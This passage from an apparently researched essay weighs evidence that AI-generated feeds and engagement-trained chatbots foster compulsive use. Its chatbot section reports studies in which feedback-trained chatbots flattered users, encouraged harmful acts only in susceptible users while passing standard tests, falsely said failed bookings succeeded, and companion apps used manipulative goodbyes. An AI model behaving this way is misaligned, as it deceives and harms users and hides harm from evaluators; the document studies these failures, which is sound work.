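Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether the model's predictions are related to engagement. They took the first minute of 48 popular videos and checked whether predicted brain activity was higher at the moments people replay most, according to graphs YouTube publishes.

They reduced the predictions for each second t to one number,

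e(t) = √[(P₁(t)² + P₂(t)² + … + Pᵥ(t)²) / V],

where each P is the predicted activity at one point on the cortex and V is the number of points, 20,484. The value is large when the model expects strong activity, whether above or below the baseline.

People often replay the opening of a video, and predicted activity also tends to change over a clip, so the two could rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the content. Sahu and Pandey therefore removed a smooth trend over time from both series before comparing them. The result is a partial correlation. They calculated it for other signals too:

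| Signal | Average partial correlation with replays |
|---|---|
| TRIBE, whole cortex | 0.058 |
| TRIBE, ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region linked to value | 0.088 |
| Predicted similarity between four people's brain responses | −0.04 |
| Loudness of the soundtrack | 0.040 |
| Movement in the picture | −0.061 |

None of the brain signals had a score reliably different from zero, and TRIBE's whole-cortex signal was not significantly better than loudness. Noise in the replay data probably doesn't explain these results, because the replay graphs were consistent enough for a perfect predictor to score about 0.9.

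The average correlation between TRIBE's whole-cortex signal and replays has a 90 percent confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.14. The data therefore exclude an average above about 0.14, but a true value of 0.1 remains possible. Even a correlation of 0.14 would account for only 2 percent of the variation in replays.

One of the checks shows how easily a company selling "brain-based" predictions could report a misleading result in good faith. Sahu and Pandey trained a second model to predict replays from TRIBE's output, and it reached a correlation of 0.47 on videos it hadn't seen. But a control that used only the average replay curve of the other videos, without the brain predictions, also reached 0.47. With a stricter correction for time, the second model's predictions fitted a video's own replay curve no better than another video's.

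The null result is based on predicted activity in the cortex, so it doesn't rule out a signal in measured activity in the nucleus accumbens, where Tong and colleagues found theirs. Tong and colleagues also compared whole videos, while Sahu and Pandey's main test compared moments within a video. Sahu and Pandey did check whether TRIBE could rank the 48 videos by views or likes, and it couldn't. But every video had at least 80,000 views, so the sample contained no real failures to distinguish from the hits.

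Replays are also a poor measure of compulsive use. Someone might replay part of a cooking video to check how much salt to add, while a person who scrolls until three in the morning may never replay anything. The null result therefore doesn't rule out that some brain signal predicts compulsion, or that a video built to produce extreme predicted brain activity would keep people watching longer than these ordinary videos did.

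Those possibilities are not evidence that TRIBE can score how likely a video is to go viral. Tools that use it this way are unproven until someone shows that their scores predict the performance of new videos, including unpopular ones, better than simple features such as loudness do. A platform would also have little need for such tools, because it already records how long people watch.

### From a neuron to a person

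For many single neurons, the evolved pictures meet the conditions that make a stimulus supernormal. With firing rate as the response and the photographs the monkey viewed as the natural reference set, the best evolved picture clearly beat the best photograph in about half of the experiments. The cost condition hardly applies here, because the neuron only fires faster for a tenth of a second.

Nobody has shown the same for a person's behaviour. The monkeys in Ponce and colleagues' experiments had to keep their eyes on a fixed point, so the results don't show whether they would have chosen to look at the evolved pictures for longer. One neuron is also a very small part of the system that makes such a choice. A picture that excites it strongly may have little effect on most other neurons, and the animal could find it dull.

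In human brain scans, generated pictures have activated a face region and a body region more strongly than selected photographs did, but they only matched the photographs in the amygdala. Neither result shows that anyone would look at the generated pictures for longer. The mood task in *MindPilot* comes closer to measuring behaviour, because people deliberately reported the feedback it used. It would test the premise if the same people also rated the most cheerful photographs the researchers could find. Higher scores for the generated pictures would then support the premise.

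## Whether generating for one user beats choosing from a large pool

In the amygdala scans, choosing from 72,000 photographs worked about as well as generating new pictures. A video feed has a far larger pool and a record of what each person has watched. The fourth premise of the "digital heroin" argument is that content generated for one person would attract that person more strongly than the best items such a feed can find.

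### What a larger pool adds

If the appeal of clips to one viewer follows a bell curve, the best of a million clips will on average be about 4.9 standard deviations more appealing than the average clip, and the best of a billion about 6.1. Making the pool a thousand times larger therefore adds only about 1.2 standard deviations, because exceptional clips are so rare.

A feed doesn't know which clip is best, because it has only predictions. If those predictions have a correlation of ρ (rho) with true appeal, the clip with the highest prediction has an average appeal of

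ρ × m(N),

where m(N) is the average appeal of the best of N clips. With a correlation of 0.5, the feed gets only half of what the pool offers, since a clip often comes first partly because the model overrated it.

| Clips in the pool | Appeal of the best clip | Appeal of the chosen clip, ρ = 0.5 | Appeal of the chosen clip, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| A million | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
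| A billion | 6.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

In a pool of a million clips, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.5, while making the pool a thousand times larger adds about 0.6. So a generator that only supplied more ordinary clips would help little more than a modest improvement in ranking would.

Pool size matters more for heavy users, because they use up the best clips. Someone who watches 200 clips a day without repeats gets through 73,000 in a year. Even with perfect predictions, the best 73,000 of a million clips have an average appeal of 1.9, compared with 4.0 for the best 73,000 of a billion. An endless supply might therefore matter most to heavy users. But new uploads refill the pool. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*, reports that almost 45 percent of the Reels (short videos) that Instagram recommended in the third quarter of 2026 were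 less than a day old.

Real appeal may not follow a bell curve. A larger pool helps more than these figures imply if each viewer would love a few clips far more than the curve predicts, and less if appeal levels off near the top.

### Gains from better ranking

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, keeps finding ways to improve its predictions. Hutchinson reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said ranking changes in the third quarter of 2026 raised the time people spent on Reels by over 4 percent. Meta's *2026* (2026), a post about its plans, credits ranking changes in the last quarter of 2025 with a 7 percent increase in views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook, and changes to Threads with a 20 percent increase in time spent there.

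Not every update has such a large effect. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* reports that the largest Reels ranking update up to the second quarter of 2026 raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15 percent. A session begins when someone opens the app, so it may be much easier to make people stay longer than to make them come back more often. However, the figures cover different measures and different updates, and they come from Meta, which has an interest in impressing investors.

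Part of the increase in time spent on Reels came from a model that ranks a sequence of videos together instead of scoring each one separately. In principle, such a model could learn how strong and weak clips should follow one another, which would allow some control over the feed's reward schedule without generating any videos. Li doesn't say whether the model has learned this.

Generative AI can also improve a feed without making any videos. In August 2023, a large Asian short-video platform gave about a million creators of user-generated content (UGC) a tool that suggested titles for their uploads. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that viewers spent 0.9 percent more time on videos by creators who had the tool than on videos by a control group. Viewers on this platform rarely notice titles, but the ranking system uses them, and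 it predicted likes, shares and follows more accurately when creators had the tool.

The tool helped mainly by adding titles to videos that would otherwise have had none, since only about 61 percent of videos had titles beforehand. When a creator would have written a title anyway, using the AI's title reduced viewing on average. The experiment randomized creators, not viewers, so some of the extra viewing may have shifted from the control group's videos. It therefore doesn't show that anyone spent more time on the platform.

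Meta (2025) told investors that improvements to its recommendation systems would bring greater benefits as the volume of AI-created content grew. The formula also shows larger gains in larger pools, since raising the correlation by 0.1 adds 0.49 in a pool of a million and 0.61 in a pool of a billion. A company could therefore add generated clips to the pool and use its recommendation system to select from them, without making anything for a particular viewer.

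### When a generator can do better

A generator that makes ordinary clips and keeps the one with the highest predicted appeal has no advantage over a feed. To match a feed that chooses from a pool of a million clips, it would have to make a million. It can do better only if the clips it makes for a viewer appeal to that viewer more, on average, than the clips in the pool.

Suppose the generator makes 100 clips whose average appeal to one viewer is 2, with the same spread as the pool. The best of 100 is about 2.5 above their average, so with a correlation of 0.5 the chosen clip has an appeal of 2 + 0.5 × 2.5, or 3.25, slightly more than the 3.0 from a pool of a billion. But the generator's average clip would have to appeal to the viewer more than about 98 percent of the pool does, and nobody has shown that a video generator can do this for entertainment.

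Generating for one user most plausibly beats choosing from a large pool when the pool has little that the user wants. A man who restores one model of 1960s tractor might find only a dozen good videos about it, and a generator could make him a new one every evening. A generator could also make clips of a viewer's own dog exploring Mars, which no pool contains. But in these cases the generator does better by supplying what the pool lacks, and its clips needn't be supernormal.

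A generator could also exaggerate features beyond anything in the pool, as a supernormal stimulus would require, but its predictor is least reliable for such clips because it was trained on reactions to existing ones. If the correlation among the 100 clips dropped to 0.2, the chosen clip's appeal would be 2.5, well below that of the clip chosen from the pool of a billion. Searching harder can make the problem worse, because the clips with the highest predicted appeal will increasingly be those whose appeal the predictor overestimates most.

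A company could correct its predictor by showing people unusual clips and retraining it on their reactions. But a clip made for one user yields only that person's reaction, whereas a popular video in a feed can yield millions.

### How Kuaishou generates advertisements

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose app has over 400 million daily users, has combined a feed with a video generator. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, describe the system and believe it is the first of its kind to run at this scale. It works in four steps:

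1. A model converts each existing video into two lists of numbers, one for its content, such as the people and topics in it, and one for its style, such as rhythm and atmosphere. The system then compresses each list into four codes, each with 8,192 possible values.
2. A recommender uses a person's profile and past behaviour to predict the codes of the video they will want next. An ordinary recommender of this type would then look for an existing video with matching codes.
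3. A language model turns the predicted codes into a shot-by-shot script. For an advertisement, it also receives information about the product.
4. Three AI agents make the video from the script. One plans the pictures, another adds speech and music, and the third adds subtitles, effects and a prompt to act, such as a button. The agents can go back over their work, but only for two rounds.

The codes let the recommender and the generator exchange information, because these numbers can describe both videos someone has watched and videos that don't exist yet. In Cheng and colleagues' example, a woman aged 25 to 34 has shown an interest in baby care, household essentials and good-value shopping. The recommender predicts codes that fit these interests, and the generator turns the codes into an advertisement.

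Kuaishou trains the system mainly on user feedback, such as clicks, likes, saves and purchases. Video quality and a match with the person's predicted interests serve as minimum requirements. In simplified form, the reward for a video is

reward = feedback − a × (shortfall in interest match) − b × (shortfall in quality).

A shortfall is zero if the video meets the requirement. The weights a and b adjust during training according to how far the videos miss the requirements. Training therefore stops rewarding extra polish once a video is good enough, but it always rewards more clicks or purchases.

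Real feedback is rare and slow, so Kuaishou supplements it with engagement estimates from the ranking models it already uses. These models learned from people's reactions to earlier videos, so they are vulnerable to the problem with unusual clips, and the generator could learn to produce videos that they overrate. Cheng and colleagues don't report how accurate the estimates are for generated videos. Their training method also penalizes the generator for moving far from its starting point, which probably reduces this risk but also discourages extreme output that might be supernormal.

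Predicting a person's interests takes about a tenth of a second, but the agents take about three minutes to make a video. The system therefore doesn't react to a viewer within seconds, which the "digital heroin" argument assumes it would. Instead, Kuaishou makes videos ahead of time and stores them by interest code. If a stored video matches all the predicted codes, the person sees it immediately. If only the content matches, they see that video while the system schedules a version in the right style. If nothing matches, they see a video with similar codes, and the system queues the missing one to be made.

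Two people with the same predicted codes can therefore see the same video. This is closer to choosing from a pool that automatically adds missing videos than to generating for each user.

### What the extra revenue shows

Kuaishou tested several versions of the system on live traffic and compared their advertising revenue:

| System | Compared with the older ranking system | Compared with the generative recommender |
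|---|---|---|
| Generative recommender, which chooses existing videos | +3.53% | – |
| The same, with the better interest codes | +4.46% | +0.90% |
| Full system, with generated videos | +5.46% | +1.87% |

In Cheng and colleagues' table, better codes gave a gain of 0.90 percent while the system was still choosing from existing videos. Everything the full system added gave a further gain of about 0.96 percent (1.0187 ÷ 1.0090), so the table doesn't support their attribution of the whole 1.87 percent to video generation.

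Some of the 0.96 percent could come from better predictions of what people want rather than from generation. The full system also includes the new reward training, which Kuaishou applied to both the recommender and the generator. The table also has no margins of error, although a 1 percent difference in revenue can be reliable in a test with enough users.

Better selection accounts for 4.46 of the 5.46 percentage points of improvement over the older ranking system. Generation added the other 1 point, which still seems worthwhile because 1 percent of revenue is a lot of money for a company of this size. But the commercial gain is small, and nothing in the result suggests a new kind of stimulus.

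Advertising is also a relatively easy test for a generator, because the existing pool is much weaker than the pool of entertainment. An advertiser may have only a few videos for a product, and viewers rarely choose to watch them. Cheng and colleagues asked 20 people to compare the agents' videos with those from a more rigid production pipeline. They preferred the agents' videos in 52.9 percent of comparisons and the pipeline's in 34.4 percent. But that test doesn't show how the agents' videos compare with the best human-made advertisements or with a viewer's favourite entertainment.

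Revenue also doesn't measure compulsion. A parent who sees a useful advertisement for a pram may click on it, buy the pram and close the app. Revenue would rise even though the parent spent less time watching. To learn whether generated videos made anyone's use harder to control, Kuaishou would have to measure something like failed attempts to stop.

### Sora and Vibes

OpenAI released the Sora app in September 2025, hoping to start a social network where people shared AI-generated clips. Users could put themselves into the videos, which an ordinary feed can't offer. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that Sora topped Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT. By January, downloads had fallen 45 percent, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

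This was a poor result for a product that some people had expected to be irresistible, but it is weak evidence about the clips themselves. Downloads count new users, so they can fall while existing users watch more. OpenAI also wanted to narrow its focus and free up scarce computing power, which Sora used heavily. A company might close even a compelling app if each hour of viewing cost more than it earned.

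Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, inside its Meta AI app that same September. Daily downloads then rose from under 200,000 to 300,000, according to Similarweb analytics data reported in *Meta AI app surges past 2.7 million daily users* (Çelebi, 2025). The timing suggests that Vibes attracted people, but Tom's Guide's *Meta AI’s mobile app just crossed 2 million daily users* notes that Meta may have promoted the app on Facebook or Instagram, which Similarweb's data would not show. The app also includes a chatbot, so many of its 2.7 million daily users may not have come for Vibes.

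More recent figures for the separate Vibes app on Android are much smaller. AppGoblin's *Vibes*, a page of third-party estimates from summer 2026, gives about 1.4 million installs and 136,000 monthly users. If both estimates are right, only about one install in ten was used in a given month. These figures exclude iPhones and anyone who watches Vibes inside another Meta app, so the total audience could be considerably larger. Still, there is no sign that many people are abandoning ordinary feeds for Vibes.

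Meta also says that the number of people generating media in Meta AI each day tripled in the year to the last quarter of 2025. This is poor evidence that generated clips hold people's attention, because making a birthday picture for a friend is very different from watching clips for hours.

### AI music on Deezer

Better figures are available for music, because the streaming service Deezer tries to detect every fully AI-generated track. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company press release, reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day in October 2026. They made up more than half of new tracks on peak days, but only 1 to 3 percent of streams.

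Deezer found that up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were faked to collect royalties. If the same share applied in 2026, real listeners' plays of AI tracks would make up roughly 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

That share doesn't mean listeners compared AI music with human music and rejected it, because Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. New tracks also compete with decades of familiar music. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with new human tracks by unknown artists, with no AI labels and the same chance of being recommended.

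AI music reaches ordinary listeners. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57 percent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74 percent of music streaming users thought they had none.

The 57 percent includes anyone with even one AI-generated track. If everyone had 500 songs and each song had a 0.17 percent chance of being AI-generated, 57 percent of people would have at least one. AI tracks are therefore widespread, but they could still be a tiny part of what people listen to.

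AI music can also pass as human-made. Deezer's 2025 survey gave people a blind test with two AI songs and one human song, and 97 percent couldn't tell which were AI-generated. A track that is hard to distinguish from human music falls within the natural reference set. To be supernormal, it would have to draw a stronger response than the listener's favourite songs.

What people know about a song can affect their response too. In the 2026 survey, 41 percent of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, and 69 percent of all respondents thought it threatened artists' livelihoods. Someone who would have played a song repeatedly might skip it after seeing it labelled as AI-generated. Market figures for labelled tracks could therefore underestimate how appealing the sound is, and a blind test could overestimate how much people would listen in practice.

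### An audience of one

The weak market results of Sora, Vibes and AI music on Deezer count against the idea that AI content is automatically more compelling than human content, but much less against the "digital heroin" argument's premise about per-user generation. None of this content was made to maximize the response of one particular viewer or listener. Sora and Vibes let people make clips and share them with others, and Deezer concludes that most AI tracks on its service exist to collect royalties from fake plays.

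Supporters who use this reply to discount Sora's decline can't then cite its early success as evidence for per-user generation. The remaining evidence is Kuaishou's system, which comes closer to the premise but tailors videos to interest codes and sells advertising. The premise is therefore untested for video and music, rather than refuted.

Cost may explain why nobody has run the obvious test in public. A company can spread the cost of one clip in a feed over a million views, but it has to recover the cost of a clip made for one person from a single view. If a fifteen-second clip cost one cent to generate, an hour of new clips would cost $2.40 per viewer, and the company would have to earn at least that much more than it earns from an ordinary feed. Kuaishou reduces the cost by storing videos and showing them to anyone whose codes match.

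This obstacle could shrink quickly if generation becomes cheaper. Cheng and colleagues plan to speed up the agents until the system can generate videos on the fly. Even then, a company would have to show that a new clip holds a viewer's attention better than the best stored one to justify the expense. Text is already cheap enough to generate for each person, and no feed stores ready-made replies to what someone has just typed to a chatbot.

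## Chatbots and companions trained on user approval

Chatbots already generate every reply for one person, and the companies that run them record how that person responds. Chatbots are therefore the best place to test the fifth premise of the "digital heroin" argument, that training on engagement raises compulsive use even if nobody intends it.

### Turning conversations into a reward model

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company made them more engaging. It didn't need paid raters, because users' ordinary behaviour supplied the labels. The method had three steps:

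1. The company collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot's reply, and labelled the replies good or bad. In one version, a reply was good if the user went on to send at least two more messages. In another, it was good if the user didn't press the retry button to get a different reply.
2. A small language model learned to predict the label from the recent conversation. This was the reward model.
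3. Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

The chatbot's parameters stayed the same, and the reward model processed only the last couple of hundred words. The system therefore adapted to the current conversation, not to a long-term profile of the user.

Chai tested three reward models on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared each group with users whose chatbot had no reward model:

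| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 percent of users returned without a reward model, about 13 percent would return with the best one.

The first reward model produced the longest conversations but the smallest increase in returning users, so a company's choice of label matters a lot. The retry label mainly penalizes replies that people dislike. Training on it may have brought some users back just because the chatbot, which was weak by later standards, produced less nonsense.

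Irvine and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that training on engagement raises engagement. But they didn't measure lost sleep, distress or failed attempts to quit, so we can't tell whether any of the increase was compulsive. Their paper also leaves a few results blank.

### When users approve of harmful replies

Many developers train chatbots on approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, instead of engagement. Approval has a similar weakness, because people sometimes approve of replies that are bad for them. One result is sycophancy, in which the chatbot flatters users or agrees with them whether or not they are right.

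Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, which are language models that play the part of people. The chatbot had already been through safety training.

In one setting, the simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot did encourage them. In another, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when its booking tool had failed.

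The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval by half a point among the 2 percent of users who are susceptible to it and lowers approval by half a point among everyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower average approval by 0.48 points, but encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it by 0.01 points, a small gain that training would still reward.

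As with sensitization, averages can hide harm to a minority. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the harm in this case, because the chatbot trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

The remedies were unreliable too. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When another model was used to filter out harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

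Williams and colleagues designed the simulated feedback to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do the same. The descriptions of susceptible users also implied that they were gullible, although the researchers report that the result didn't depend on this. Training on longer conversations was unstable, so each one lasted only one or two exchanges, and the chatbot couldn't learn to build up someone's dependence over weeks.

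A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. The company later explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. People who tried the update before release had seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have stopped the launch.

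This is good evidence that training on approval can change a chatbot in ways its developer doesn't want. It is weaker evidence about compulsion, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't report any effect on compulsive use.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition of attachment and doesn't show that training caused the attachment. The company also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

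### Replies to goodbyes

Some companion apps try to keep people talking after they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They ran 200 conversations on each app, with GPT-4o playing a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

Five of the six apps used emotional manipulation in an average of 37 percent of their replies. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. The sixth, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used none.

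The researchers tested whether the replies keep people chatting by having 1,161 people talk with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

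| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in a written description | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

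The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the other replies often made them angry enough to answer back. People didn't stay because they expected to enjoy the conversation. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

These results suggest that training on conversation length would reward all five manipulative replies. A company that trained on return visits might discourage the clingy and threatening ones, since they made people want to leave the app. But it would have little reason to discourage the hint, which kept people longest without putting them off.

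The effect is small in absolute terms, because even the hint kept people less than a minute and a half longer than an ordinary farewell did. In three sets of chatbot conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, users said goodbye only 12 to 23 percent of the time, so chatbots often have no chance to use the tactic. The experiments also didn't follow anyone long enough to see whether they developed a problem.

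The audit also does not show that engagement training caused the replies. On several apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may have been possessive because their creators wrote them that way. Chai had published a method for training on engagement, yet its rate of manipulative replies was the lowest of the five apps that produced any. This is weak evidence against a simple link, although Chai may have changed its methods since 2023.

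### Do enjoyment and wanting move apart?

Incentive-sensitization theory implies that people can come to want a thing more without enjoying it more. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in people who talked to a chatbot for a month.

The researchers controlled the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it processed text. They changed the strength of the effect by multiplying the vector by a setting, λ. At λ = 1, the chatbot joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and took a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal. The steering vector worked better than written instructions, which users could override by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

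The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five settings from −1 to 1. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

The researchers measured liking by having participants rate how likeable and engaging each conversation was. They measured wanting by having participants rate each Friday how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, a feeling the researchers call separation distress. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

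In the first conversation, people found the friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly chatbots slightly less engaging than at first and the cold ones more so. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with friendlier chatbots. At the end of the month, users of the friendly chatbots also reported an intention to seek AI companionship in future that was about 6 points stronger.

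So enjoyment and the wish to continue diverged, as the theory would predict. But the changes were small, and some of the rise in distress may have come from the question itself. Most of the rise occurred in the last week, when the question was about losing the chatbot for good rather than just until Monday.

Sadness is also an indirect measure of wanting. The researchers paid participants and fixed their schedule, so people couldn't show wanting by opening the app more often. The main behavioural test came at the end, when participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot for no extra pay. About 44 percent did, with no significant difference between the friendly and cold chatbots.

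Kirk and colleagues also checked whether each person's liking and separation distress rose or fell over the month. In 23 percent of people, liking fell while distress rose, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. That is less than the 28 percent expected if the two changes were unrelated, given that liking fell in 41 percent of people overall and distress rose in 68 percent.

The randomized comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who had a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. The difference was larger between friendly chatbots that discussed emotions and cold ones that discussed policy, at one more person for every 11.

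Enjoyment and attachment were highest at a moderate level of friendliness (about λ = 0.5) and lower at λ = 1, much as gull chicks preferred rods of medium thickness. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be friendlier. The median 2025 model was equivalent to about λ = 0.28, so developers could still increase attachment by making their models somewhat friendlier.

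Approval training would give developers a reason to make chatbots friendlier, because they usually collect ratings from short, single conversations, and friendly chatbots had their largest advantage in the first conversation. Sycophancy also increased with λ, which suggests that training for warmth may also produce flattery.

Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much people liked it, though they clearly noticed the memory. This is some evidence that tailoring replies to one person doesn't make a chatbot much more compelling. However, adding notes about past conversations is a fairly crude form of tailoring, and nobody had trained the chatbot to use those notes to hold that person's attention.

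Four weeks with the friendly chatbots had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health, compared with the cold ones. People who discussed emotional topics ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a similar trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

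People with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. But after the researchers adjusted for time spent, the voice users scored lower on emotional dependence and problematic use. A feature can therefore increase use without an obvious increase in dependence. The adjustment makes this result hard to interpret, though, because the voice itself affected how long people used ChatGPT. At six minutes a day, it compares about average voice users with text users who may have been unusually keen.

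Across the whole trial, people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less social, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so the heavy use may not have caused these problems. For example, a person going through a divorce might talk to ChatGPT more and also see fewer friends. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall.

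Few participants came close to compulsive use. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, and after the first week the average score for problematic use was 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1.

A trial of ordinary adults may include too few of the people most relevant to research on dependence. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. Researchers could recruit from that group.

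Research from 2026 continues to link companion use to poor wellbeing. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing, through less contact with people. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier work in which people turned to companions because they were lonely, and continued use risked making the loneliness worse. If loneliness increases use and use also increases loneliness, a simple correlation between the two will reflect both effects.

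*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether companions replace human contact. The two strongest studies it covers, a four-week trial and a survey that followed people for 12 months, both lacked a comparison group without AI.

### What self-described addicts report

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums by people who feel addicted to chatbots. "AI Genie" refers to getting exactly what one wants with very little effort, which the researchers think is the main reason for the addiction.

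They identified three types. The most common, with 125 cases, was escapist roleplay, in which people became absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. Another 86 cases involved emotional attachment to a chatbot as a friend or partner. In the remaining 13, people couldn't stop asking questions. (The other posts didn't give enough information to assign a type.)

Preoccupation with chatbots appeared in 55 percent of the 197 entries that described symptoms, conflict with work or other parts of life in 32 percent, and failed attempts to cut down in 23 percent. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app and had lost interest in almost everything else. These accounts match the definition of compulsive use quite closely.

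However, a self-selected sample like this can't show how common the problem is. The researchers searched for terms such as "addiction" and "hooked", so people who use chatbots happily, or who stopped without difficulty, were unlikely to appear. The percentages cover only what people chose to write, and people could have had symptoms they didn't mention. The researchers also couldn't check the accounts or diagnose anyone.

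The sample can't establish the cause either. In 22 cases, people described maladaptive daydreaming, fantasizing so much that it interferes with daily life. Some had struggled with it long before they tried a chatbot. A chatbot might have made the problem worse or replaced some other way of escaping. A study that followed daydreamers with and without access to chatbots could help distinguish these explanations.

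Several accounts suggest that chatbots appeal to people by supplying things they can't find elsewhere. One user wanted a very specific sexual scenario and said the chatbot's version might not have been well written, but nothing else offered it. Such a reply needn't be supernormal to appeal, because it fills a gap, as a new video does for the tractor restorer.

The advice that people found helpful fits this too. For the roleplay users, switching to writing, drawing, games or hobbies helped in 18 of 19 reports. Across all types, simply trying to stop helped in 13 reports and failed in 15. People who had found a good substitute may have been more likely to write about it, so the difference could be smaller than it looks.

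### Better than company, or better than being alone?

De Freitas argues that companions are "hyper attachment objects" because they combine advantages that people usually have to get from different sources. This is close to calling them social supernormal stimuli. A dog doesn't judge its owner but can't discuss a bad day at work. A friend can discuss it but may be asleep, busy or critical. A companion is always available, replies to what the user says, appears to understand, and rarely criticizes. This combination resembles how the red rod's separate features added up for gull chicks.

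Some companions also act as if they need the user. De Freitas suggests that this appeals to people's urge to care for others, so that leaving means abandoning someone as well as losing a source of comfort. In the goodbye experiments, guilt did not explain why people stayed, but participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes. De Freitas predicts a stronger effect in people who have become attached, which researchers could test.

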